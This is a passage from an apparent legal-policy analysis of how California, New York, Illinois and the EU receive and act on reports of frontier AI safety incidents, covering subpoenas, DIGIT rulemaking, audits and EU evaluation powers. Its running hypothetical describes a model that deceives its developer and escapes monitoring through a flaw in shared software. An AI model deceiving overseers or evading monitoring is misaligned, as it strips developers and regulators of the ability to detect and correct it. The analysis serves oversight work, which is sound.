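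Cal OES or the attorney general "may transmit" reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The law doesn't require them to, although CalMatters, a California news organization, reported in December 2025 that legislators and the governor would receive the reports. Cal OES doesn't have to send anything to the attorney general either. The list of recipients doesn't include other developers, regulators in other states or the European Commission.

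Before sending a report, the office must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Trade secrets and cybersecurity will usually be reasons for caution. Public safety and national security could be reasons either to send a report or to withhold it, since withholding it may leave another agency unaware of a danger. The law sets no method for weighing these risks, and none of them rules out sending a report.

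The Legislature exempted the reports from the California Public Records Act, stating that disclosure could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". Cal OES's annual summary must also be anonymized, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the agency followed up a particular report.

The section gives Cal OES no express power to demand answers, open an inquiry, issue a warning or order a fix. Cal OES can adopt regulations only to accept federal reporting rules as a substitute for California's. Unlike New York's office, it can't use regulations to require more information after an incident.

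### How an incident can expose a violation

SB 53 penalizes violations, such as a developer's failure to report an incident or follow its own safety framework, but not the incident itself. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with $200 million in annual revenue could fail to report an incident, or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, without owing a civil penalty under the act. The July draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, which would have exposed that company to penalties.

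The penalties may have applied to very few companies at first. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, said that on 26 January 2026 OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer and xAI was the only other publicly known frontier developer. However, Anthropic had told legislators that the bill would govern developers like itself.

For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The act has no method for counting violations. If a company ignored one of its own monitoring rules for 30 days, the attorney general might argue that this was 30 violations, and the company would presumably reply that it was one.

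A large developer's duty to follow its published framework matters most after an incident. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, protects unreleased model weights and manages risk from internal use.

Suppose a company's framework promises that staff will review every alert from its monitoring system within a day. After a model evades the company's controls, investigators find a month of unread alerts. The company has broken the law by leaving them unread, whether or not the model hurt anyone. If staff had reviewed every alert on time and the model had still escaped notice, the company would owe no penalty for breaking that promise.

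Investigators could also find other violations in the same investigation. For example, the company may have falsely told the public that it reviewed its alerts promptly, or it may have assessed the risk of its internal models evading oversight but never sent Cal OES the required summary.

Because a developer writes its own framework, it can protect itself by promising little. The attorney general would struggle to prove that a developer had broken a vague commitment to "monitor models appropriately". The audits in the July draft would have identified such wording. A developer can also weaken its framework after an incident, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, so the attorney general could see what it had dropped.

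The attorney general can learn of an incident from a company's employees as well as from Cal OES. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. According to LawAI, California's general whistleblower law also protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to the government. That law does not protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models for dangerous behavior.

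### Subpoenas under the Government Code

California's general law on investigative subpoenas is much older than SB 53. Section 11180 of the California Government Code lets "the head of each department" investigate subjects under the department's jurisdiction and violations of any law or of the department's own rules and orders. An investigation can proceed as follows:

1. **Subpoena.** Under section 11184, the department head issues subpoenas, which must be consistent with the state and federal constitutions. They can require testimony, answers to written questions, or documents.
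2. **Petition.** If a witness refuses, section 11187 lets the department head ask a superior court, California's trial court, to order compliance.
3. **Court order.** The California Government Code gives the court power to compel the testimony, the answers or the documents.
4. **Contempt.** A court can punish a company that defies its order.

The attorney general can use these powers as head of California's Department of Justice. In a dispute that reached the California Supreme Court, a company called Rocklite ignored a demand for documents and then a January 1961 court order to give them to the attorney general. The lower court found the company and its officers in contempt, fined the company $500 and ordered the officers to jail until the company handed them over.

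The statute covers violations of any law, and the attorney general enforces SB 53, so a suspected breach of SB 53 fits it well. The attorney general could demand the logs, alerts and internal messages that the incident report left out, and doesn't have to prove a violation first, because the investigation is meant to find out whether there was one.

It is much less clear whether Cal OES can use the same power. Its director would have to count as the head of a "department", and Cal OES is formally the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. A developer could argue that an office serving the governor is not a department, and that a duty to review incident reports doesn't give Cal OES jurisdiction over the incidents. Cal OES could answer that its director runs a large state body, and that SB 53 put frontier AI incidents within its jurisdiction by requiring it to receive and review the reports.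 SB 53 doesn't settle the question, and a developer subpoenaed by Cal OES would have good reason to challenge the subpoena.

The two offices could avoid that dispute by working together. Under section 11180.5 of the California Government Code (2007 edition), a state agency may help investigate unlawful activity at the attorney general's request if the matter is reasonably related to the agency's jurisdiction. The attorney general could issue the subpoena and ask Cal OES staff to help examine the response. But the attorney general would first need to suspect unlawful activity, and would usually need to have seen the report.

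### LawAI's criticism of the law

LawAI argues that the consequences of a report under SB 53 are unclear. Cal OES "lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior", and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless a developer has broken the law. LawAI adds that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over these risks, so sending a report to the federal government may not help.

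This criticism is about changing what a company does. If Cal OES could issue subpoenas, it would learn more about a dangerous model, but it still could not order the developer to stop using it.

The best reply is that the Legislature never meant Cal OES to regulate AI developers. The committee described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" centered on transparency. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted regulation to rest on better evidence, which incident reports can provide. If the reports reveal a serious problem, the Legislature can pass a stronger law. Until then, the police can respond to immediate threats to life, and the attorney general can hold large developers to their frameworks.

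That explains why legislators left out stronger powers, but not how the state would deal with a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone. The FAA issued its first order on the 737 MAX nine days after the Lion Air crash, and the Legislature is unlikely to pass a law that quickly. The police may also have no crime to investigate if a model has only deceived its own developer. The attorney general's power over frameworks is the strongest part of the reply, but it depends on what each company chose to promise.

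Both sides should agree that the agencies need technical staff. LawAI wants Cal OES and the attorney general to have access to specialists and to work closely together, partly because companies send incident reports to Cal OES while the law steers whistleblowers' warnings about catastrophic risk to the attorney general. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the resources its agencies receive.

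### The hypothetical report in California

In the hypothetical case, a model deceived its developer during internal work and escaped monitoring through a weakness in software that other developers also use. Nobody's life is in immediate danger, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. The developer files its short report with Cal OES on day 15 and doesn't mention the shared software.

If the company won't say how the model avoided monitoring, Cal OES could try to subpoena the information, but a dispute over the agency's authority might last months while other developers keep running the faulty software.

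Cal OES would do better to send the report to the attorney general. The report contains little that could damage the developer's cybersecurity, so the risks Cal OES must consider should not prevent this. The attorney general can then compare the report with the developer's framework. If the developer had promised to check its internal models' logs every day, the attorney general would have good reason to ask whether anyone had done so, because a model avoided monitoring. A subpoena for the logs and the developer's own investigation could also reveal the weakness in the shared software.

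If the company had skipped the checks, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, and a settlement might include a promise to fix the company's monitoring. But SB 53 would not let the attorney general order other developers to repair their copies of the software. The law's power to pass on reports might not help either, because it covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but doesn't mention records obtained by subpoena.

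If the company had made every check it promised and broken no other rule, it would owe no penalty. Cal OES could still send the original report to a federal agency, but that report doesn't mention the shared software.

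## New York and Illinois, 2025–2026: a supervising office and reports sent to the attorney general

New York and Illinois took most of their definitions and duties from California's SB 53 but changed who receives incident reports. New York developers will report to DIGIT, an office that can also make rules. Illinois developers will report to the attorney general and the emergency agency, IEMA-OHS, at the same time. In California, the attorney general may not learn of an incident unless Cal OES passes on the report.

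### Two versions of the RAISE Act

The New York Legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have required large developers to report each safety incident to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours, according to Willkie (2025). The attorney general could also have obtained a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains, and would have had the power to seek penalties.

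This version also barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After an incident, the attorney general could have argued that a company should not have released the model, even if it had followed its own protocol. Penalties could have reached $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*.

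Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on condition that the Legislature pass amendments she had agreed on with its leaders (Davis Polk describes the arrangement). She objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, S8828, repealed and replaced the original text. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

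| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | DIGIT |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Attorney general's access to the unredacted safety document | On request | No express right |
| Ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Size test for large developers | Over $100 million spent on computing power | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
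| Highest penalty | $30 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Under the original size test, set out in A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), a start-up that had spent $200 million on training but earned little would have counted as large. Under the new test, it must still report incidents but faces no civil penalty for failing to do so.

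Hochul's complaint about specificity doesn't explain why a financial regulator should receive the reports. California's Legislature also took incident reports away from the official who enforces the law, but New York gave the new recipient powers that Cal OES lacks.

### What DIGIT may do with a report

S8828 calls only for "an office" within the Department of Financial Services that answers to the department's head, the superintendent. Hochul announced DIGIT in January 2026 without giving details of its structure or authority, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). In September she named DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Department staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict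 Guidelines* reported that more full-time staff would join in the following months.

Large frontier developers pay DIGIT's operating costs in shares set by the department. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists this among the protections that go beyond California's law. This funding should make it easier to hire people who can tell whether a company's account of an incident makes sense.

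DIGIT must review every incident report from a developer and may send it to "other governmental entities". The act suggests factors to consider, including how severe the incident was, whether the risk continues and whether other bodies need to coordinate. Unlike California's law, the act doesn't limit recipients to the state's own officials and the federal government, so DIGIT could send a report to Cal OES, CISA or the European Commission.

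DIGIT must also consider sending reports to the New York attorney general, "as appropriate". This duty is weak because DIGIT could decide against sending a report without giving reasons. But its staff must consider a referral each time, and after a serious incident they would find it hard to justify not making one.

New York's officials also have more freedom to share reports, because DIGIT "may consider" the risks of sending one, such as exposing trade secrets, whereas Cal OES must consider them.

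### How a rule could make developers answer questions

S8828 doesn't require a developer to answer DIGIT's follow-up questions. The contact person that a large developer must name could decline to answer an inquiry.

DIGIT could close this gap by making a rule. Section 1429 of the act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, authorizes it to adopt rules to implement the law. The section adds that DIGIT may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". A duty to answer could work as follows:

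1. **Finding.** DIGIT determines that the extra information would facilitate safety and transparency, which is the condition the section sets.
2. **Rule.** It requires every developer that reports an incident to send a second document within, say, ten days. The document must give the cause, identify any outside software involved, state whether the model is still running and answer any written questions from DIGIT.
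3. **Penalty.** If a large developer sends nothing, the attorney general sues it for failing to "transmit a compliant document" that the act requires.

A developer could challenge the last step. The penalty applies to documents required "under this article", and the developer might argue that this covers only documents named in the statute, not ones DIGIT added later. It might also point out that DIGIT may only "consider" additional requirements. The attorney general could reply that a requirement in a rule made under the article is a requirement under the article, and that lawmakers had no reason to mention additional requirements in a rulemaking section unless DIGIT could adopt them. The attorney general has the better argument, but nobody has tested it in court.

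Because the penalty is for failing to transmit a document, DIGIT should write the rule to require written answers. A company that refused to let DIGIT interview an engineer might not owe a penalty. Smaller frontier developers would also have to follow the rule, but the act has no civil penalty for them if they don't.

DIGIT doesn't appear to have made such a rule or issued equivalent guidance by the end of November 2026. Its published work concerned routine filings. It opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* mentions guidance setting quarterly deadlines for developers' summaries of risks from internal use. New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, so DIGIT would do well to start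 before the first serious incident.

DIGIT might also get some of this information in advance, through registration. Every large developer must file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office" and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. DIGIT could use the form to ask which outside software a company uses to monitor its models. If one developer later reported a failure in that software, DIGIT would already know who else used it. A company might object that technical questions don't belong on the form, because the statute's own list for it covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts.

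### Why DIGIT can't inspect an AI company like a bank

Alston & Bird writes that New York's Department of Financial Services now has "direct regulatory authority" over large AI developers operating in the state. The department also supervises banks and insurers, and its examiners can go through a bank's records and question its managers without suspecting wrongdoing. If DIGIT had the same power over AI companies, it could send staff to a developer the day after an incident to read the logs.

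S8828 contains no examination or subpoena clause. The department can examine banks and insurers under the state's banking and insurance laws, but the Legislature put the RAISE Act in the General Business Law. DIGIT probably couldn't create an examination power by rule either. Section 1429 mentions reporting and publication, and a court would expect clearer language before letting officials enter a company's offices or compel its engineers to testify.

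The superintendent has a general subpoena power under the Financial Services Law, but it is less certain whether that power extends to the RAISE Act. The argument that it does is that DIGIT is part of the department, works under the superintendent, and arguably needs evidence to do the job the Legislature gave it. A developer would answer that the Financial Services Law is about financial products and financial fraud, and that the Legislature listed DIGIT's powers in detail without including subpoenas. The developer's argument looks stronger, at least for a company that sells no financial services.

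There are two narrower ways to get information. The department can ask a bank it supervises how the bank uses a particular model, which would produce the bank's records but not the developer's. DIGIT can also hold hearings about disclosure statements, and New York's administrative procedure law lets the officer in charge of such a hearing issue subpoenas. The subpoenas would have to concern the statement, so they would be of little use for investigating an incident unless the company had lied in the statement about something connected to it.

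The hearings are for the only penalty DIGIT can impose itself, which is $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. DIGIT can also recover unpaid assessments, but it can't fine a developer for filing an incident report late or not answering a question.

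The act forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit after the crash, but the act gives DIGIT no power to suspend a disclosure statement after an incident or to reject one that is properly completed. A company that has filed its statement and paid its share can therefore keep operating. According to The Paypers, a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work against companies that don't register.

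New York will have some independent technical help from a research center at Binghamton University, which Hochul launched on the day the portal opened. The center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, but the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. It might be able to tell DIGIT that a published framework is too vague to enforce, but it couldn't test an unreleased model after an incident unless the developer agreed.

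### The attorney general and the ASSET unit

Only the attorney general can sue for the RAISE Act's $1 million and $3 million penalties. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the act. The unit will sit in her office's Economic Justice Division, work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology and lend technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Ten days after the announcement, the office was still looking for attorneys for the unit. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes the unit as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI.

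The unit adds staff but no new legal powers. To get a company's logs, it will have to use the attorney general's existing powers. The best known is section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which allows the attorney general to issue subpoenas and go to court over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. If a company had promised to check its monitoring alerts daily and ignored them for a month, the attorney general could argue that the conduct was repeated. That would be harder to argue about a single incident report filed one day late.

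Other laws cover some incidents regardless of what the developer promised in its framework. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists two that the office has identified: the SHIELD Act, a New York law requiring reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. These could matter if a model exposed customers' personal data or broke into another company's computers, but less so if it only deceived its own developer.

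DIGIT doesn't have to refer reports to the attorney general, so the attorney general needs other ways to hear about incidents. In September 2026 James urged workers who know of dangerous or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential complaints portal. Unlike the laws in California and Illinois, S8828 has no whistleblower section, so employees who come forward in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower protections.

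### Sharing reports between states

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York securely send confidential AI safety reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Narayan is mainly concerned with the models companies use internally, which he writes are often more advanced than the ones they sell and sometimes have fewer safeguards.

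S8828 supports the claim that New York needs no new law to start, because one clause lets DIGIT send other governmental entities both incident reports and developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials must allow only authorized personnel to see reports about internal use, so the platform would have to control who could open them.

Confidentiality would be harder to guarantee once a report left New York. The act exempts transmitted reports from New York's public-records law, but an agency in another state has to follow that state's law. If that law had no suitable exemption, a journalist might be able to get the report through a records request there. DIGIT could ask recipients to sign a confidentiality agreement before it sends a report, but the agreement couldn't override the state's disclosure law.

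The sharing might also go mostly one way. The California and Illinois laws both let officials send reports to appropriate state agencies. If "state agencies" means the state's own agencies, which is the natural reading, neither law expressly allows officials to send a report to New York.

Most other states would have no reports of their own to contribute. By the end of November 2026, California, New York and Illinois appear to have been the only states with laws requiring developers to report frontier AI incidents. Crowell & Moring names only those three in describing a de facto national standard for incident reporting. Legal 500 says that Connecticut, Colorado and other states had recently passed laws on subjects including frontier models, chatbots and algorithmic pricing, but it doesn't say which state passed which. A fourth state may therefore have some rule about frontier models, though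 there is no sign that it requires incident reports.

### Illinois sends every report to the attorney general

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to IEMA-OHS and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Both offices must review the report. The attorney general's lawyers can therefore look for a possible violation themselves, without relying on IEMA-OHS to notice one in a two-sentence description or to decide whether the incident is serious enough to refer.

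With two offices receiving reports, each might assume that the other is dealing with the developer. The act doesn't specify which office should contact the developer. But it requires IEMA-OHS to consult the attorney general when it sets up the reporting system, and the two offices could use that consultation to agree on who does what. Either office may also send a report to the governor, the Illinois legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies.

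IEMA-OHS and the attorney general will both enforce the law, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says, but IEMA-OHS has a small role. Like DIGIT, it can impose penalties of $1,000 a day over disclosure statements and recover unpaid charges. Only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties, which have the same limits as New York's.

SB 315 doesn't expressly authorize either office to investigate an incident or issue a subpoena. It also has no general rulemaking clause like New York's section 1429, so IEMA-OHS would struggle to create a binding duty to answer follow-up questions. The agency can write to the contact person named in the developer's disclosure statement, but it may not get a reply.

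The Illinois attorney general is better placed to investigate because the state's general consumer-fraud statute allows the office to subpoena a business that it suspects of deceptive practices. The statute could apply if a developer had told customers that its monitoring was reliable when it wasn't. But SB 315 doesn't make a violation of its own rules a violation of the consumer-fraud statute, so a company could challenge a subpoena based only on a late incident report. The attorney general could still sue over the late report and seek documents in the lawsuit. California's attorney general has an easier time because that state's investigative statute covers violations of any law.

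Employees can help here too. SB 315's whistleblower protections resemble California's, but they also cover reports to IEMA-OHS.

Illinois could miss some incidents if the federal government adopts its own reporting rules. Both states allow a developer to follow an approved federal standard instead of the state's. New York requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of each federal incident report when it files the report. The Illinois act has no such requirement, so IEMA-OHS and the attorney general might not receive these reports unless the federal agency shared them.

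### What the Illinois audits could reveal

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies. California's legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, and New York has none.

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the developer's framework, its published transparency reports, its summaries of internal risks and the ban on false statements. Section 15 covers incident reporting, so the audit doesn't formally test whether the developer reported every incident. But the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor must check whether the developer followed it. An auditor who found an incident in the developer's records and no sign of a response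 would have reason to write about it.

The act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, says the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make the fee depend on the audit's result.

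The report must describe and explain any material departure from section 10, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Suppose an auditor writes in June 2028 that nobody reviews monitoring alerts at weekends, and a model evades its controls on a Saturday in October. The attorney general would have evidence that the company had known about the weakness for four months, which could justify a higher penalty.

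The two state offices will see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both offices. The developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The cybersecurity redactions may cover the details investigators most need after an incident.

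The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so the attorney general will know that a fuller document exists and could try to subpoena it. Legislators seem to have anticipated this, because the act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them, even though it gives the state no express right to demand them.

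The audits will also be slow. An auditor who finishes in December may describe a January incident long after the company has changed the model, and SB 315 doesn't let the state order an extra audit after an incident.

In Illinois, the duty to adopt and follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act. Large developers will already have frameworks because California and New York require them. The Illinois penalty section applies from 2027 to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the definition of a framework isn't limited to those written for Illinois. The attorney general could therefore try to penalize a company in 2027 for breaking the framework it published in California. The company would reply that Illinois hadn't yet required it to follow one.

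### The hypothetical report in New York and Illinois

Suppose the hypothetical incident, in which a model escapes monitoring through software that other developers also use, happens in March 2027. The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If the model is unreleased and runs only in California, the developer might not have to report to DIGIT. If employees in New York use it, the company must report within 72 hours of concluding that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts that give it reason to believe one has.

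DIGIT receives the same short report as Cal OES, up to 12 days earlier. It calls the company's contact person and asks how the model avoided monitoring. If DIGIT has adopted a rule on follow-up information, the company has to answer in writing or risk a lawsuit from the attorney general. DIGIT then learns the name of the software and can pass the written answer to CISA. Without the rule, the company can refuse to answer. DIGIT could still send the report to Cal OES, so that California's officials knew about the incident before the state's reporting deadline. It could also send the report to the attorney general, whose ASSET unit could compare it with the company's framework.

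The case would then go much as it would in California. The attorney general could sue only over a broken promise or another violation, and neither DIGIT nor the attorney general could use the RAISE Act to order the other developers to repair their software.

In Illinois, the attorney general would have the report by the third day. The lawyers there could begin the same comparison without waiting for another agency, but a subpoena would be open to challenge unless they suspected consumer fraud. They also couldn't consult an audit report, because the first audits won't begin until 2028. If the incident happened in March 2029 instead, the attorney general should have at least one. It might show that the developer's monitoring had a known weakness, but the developer could have redacted the name of the software.

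## The European Union, 2024–2026: powers to demand information, evaluate a model and require measures

If a developer's incident report doesn't name the faulty software, New York and Illinois may have no quick way to make the developer answer questions. The European Commission can demand the name and fine the developer for withholding it. It can also test the model and press the developer to take it off the EU market.

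The AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but not these powers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally don't have to comply until 2 August 2027.

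### Follow-up reports under the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

The article doesn't define undue delay or require a second report. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills both gaps for the companies that have signed it. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral AI, but not Meta, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

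Under Commitment 9 of the Code, a company's first report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of the model's role, and the company's response so far. The deadline depends on the type of incident and normally runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
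|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The company sends the AI Office an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it must have analyzed the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's behavior and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe any related near misses it has found. The state laws require no follow-up reports.

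The Code is voluntary, so a signatory that skips an update hasn't necessarily broken the law. To fine it, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself, for example that the company withheld relevant information about the incident. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so its four-week update schedule doesn't apply to the company, but the Commission can demand the same information from it.

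The Act gives the AI Office no deadline for responding to a report about a model. However, national authorities that supervise high-risk systems must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification, according to the text of Article 73 that Hannes Snellman reproduces.

### Requests for information

The AI Office's "first tool of choice" is "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's page of answers for companies, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The page says the Office may use formal powers when those dialogues are not enough.

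The Commission's main formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, it may ask a provider for the documentation the provider has drawn up under the Act, or for any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It doesn't need an incident report, a suspected violation or a court's permission, so it could send a request after reading a newspaper article or as a routine check. A company that decides an incident isn't reportable may still have to explain it.

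The Commission has several other ways to learn of a problem. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that companies that build products on another firm's model can complain to the AI Office, which also takes complaints about AI systems it supervises. Employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act doesn't set a fixed deadline, and a provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons. Its lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

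The main limit is that the information must help the Commission judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. This condition is usually easy to meet after an incident. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity, so a question about how a model escaped monitoring would bear on at least one duty, though a question about a rival's security probably wouldn't.

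### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons.

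At least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree to an alert, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That is 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The threshold should prevent a few worried members from triggering an inquiry, but it could also slow the panel down during a dangerous incident.

After an alert from the scientific panel, the Commission may use its investigative powers but doesn't have to. It must first inform the European AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, but the Commission can refuse. Article 90 doesn't give the panel a right to see incident reports, so its members may know less about an incident than the officials they advise.

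### Testing the model

A written answer may not be enough if the company misunderstands its own model or has a reason to play down the danger. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the Board, for either of two purposes:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after a qualified alert.

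The words "in particular" suggest that an alert is helpful but not necessary. After a serious incident, the AI Office could investigate the risk even if the panel had issued no alert and the company had answered every question.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, the Commission can also ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testing it. It can ask for the same access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging that would record the Commission's use of the model, so that the company can't see what the evaluators are looking for. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future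 of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

Three months earlier, the Commission had depended on companies to volunteer access. In May 2026, OpenAI offered to let it examine GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had not gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A provider that refuses access now risks a fine.

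An evaluation can show whether a model tends to deceive its overseers, but it may not show what the model did in a particular incident. The AI Office would need the company's logs to establish that, and it can request them under Article 91. The AI Office may also find that the developer has retrained the model since the incident. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but Article 55 has no such rule for general-purpose models.

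### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" three kinds of measures from a provider when they are "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
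- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, not Article 55, which contains the duties that matter most after an incident: reporting it, reducing systemic risk and keeping the model secure. The Commission can fine a company with poor cybersecurity for breaching Article 55, but it can request better security as a way of reducing risk only after evaluating the model and finding a serious concern.

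On the wording alone, the Commission could ask a company to withdraw or recall a model without evaluating it, but would have to evaluate it before asking for a smaller fix. In practice, a court would probably expect strong evidence before it upheld a withdrawal, and an evaluation would be the obvious way to get it.

Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behavior. For example, a developer might promise to review its monitoring alerts every day. The Commission would have to agree to this promise, unlike one in the developer's own framework.

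In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, under Article 5 of its implementing regulation. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the provider has infringed the Act. This power is the EU's closest equivalent to the FAA's emergency directives, although the FAA can issue those without finding that anyone broke a rule.

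A provider could challenge such an order. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the Act, which authorize it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither clause mentions emergency orders. The Commission could reply that proceedings lasting months would be of little use if it couldn't prevent harm in the meantime. But the provider would have a serious argument, because blocking a product is a major power to add through a procedural regulation.

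### Fines and the provider's rights

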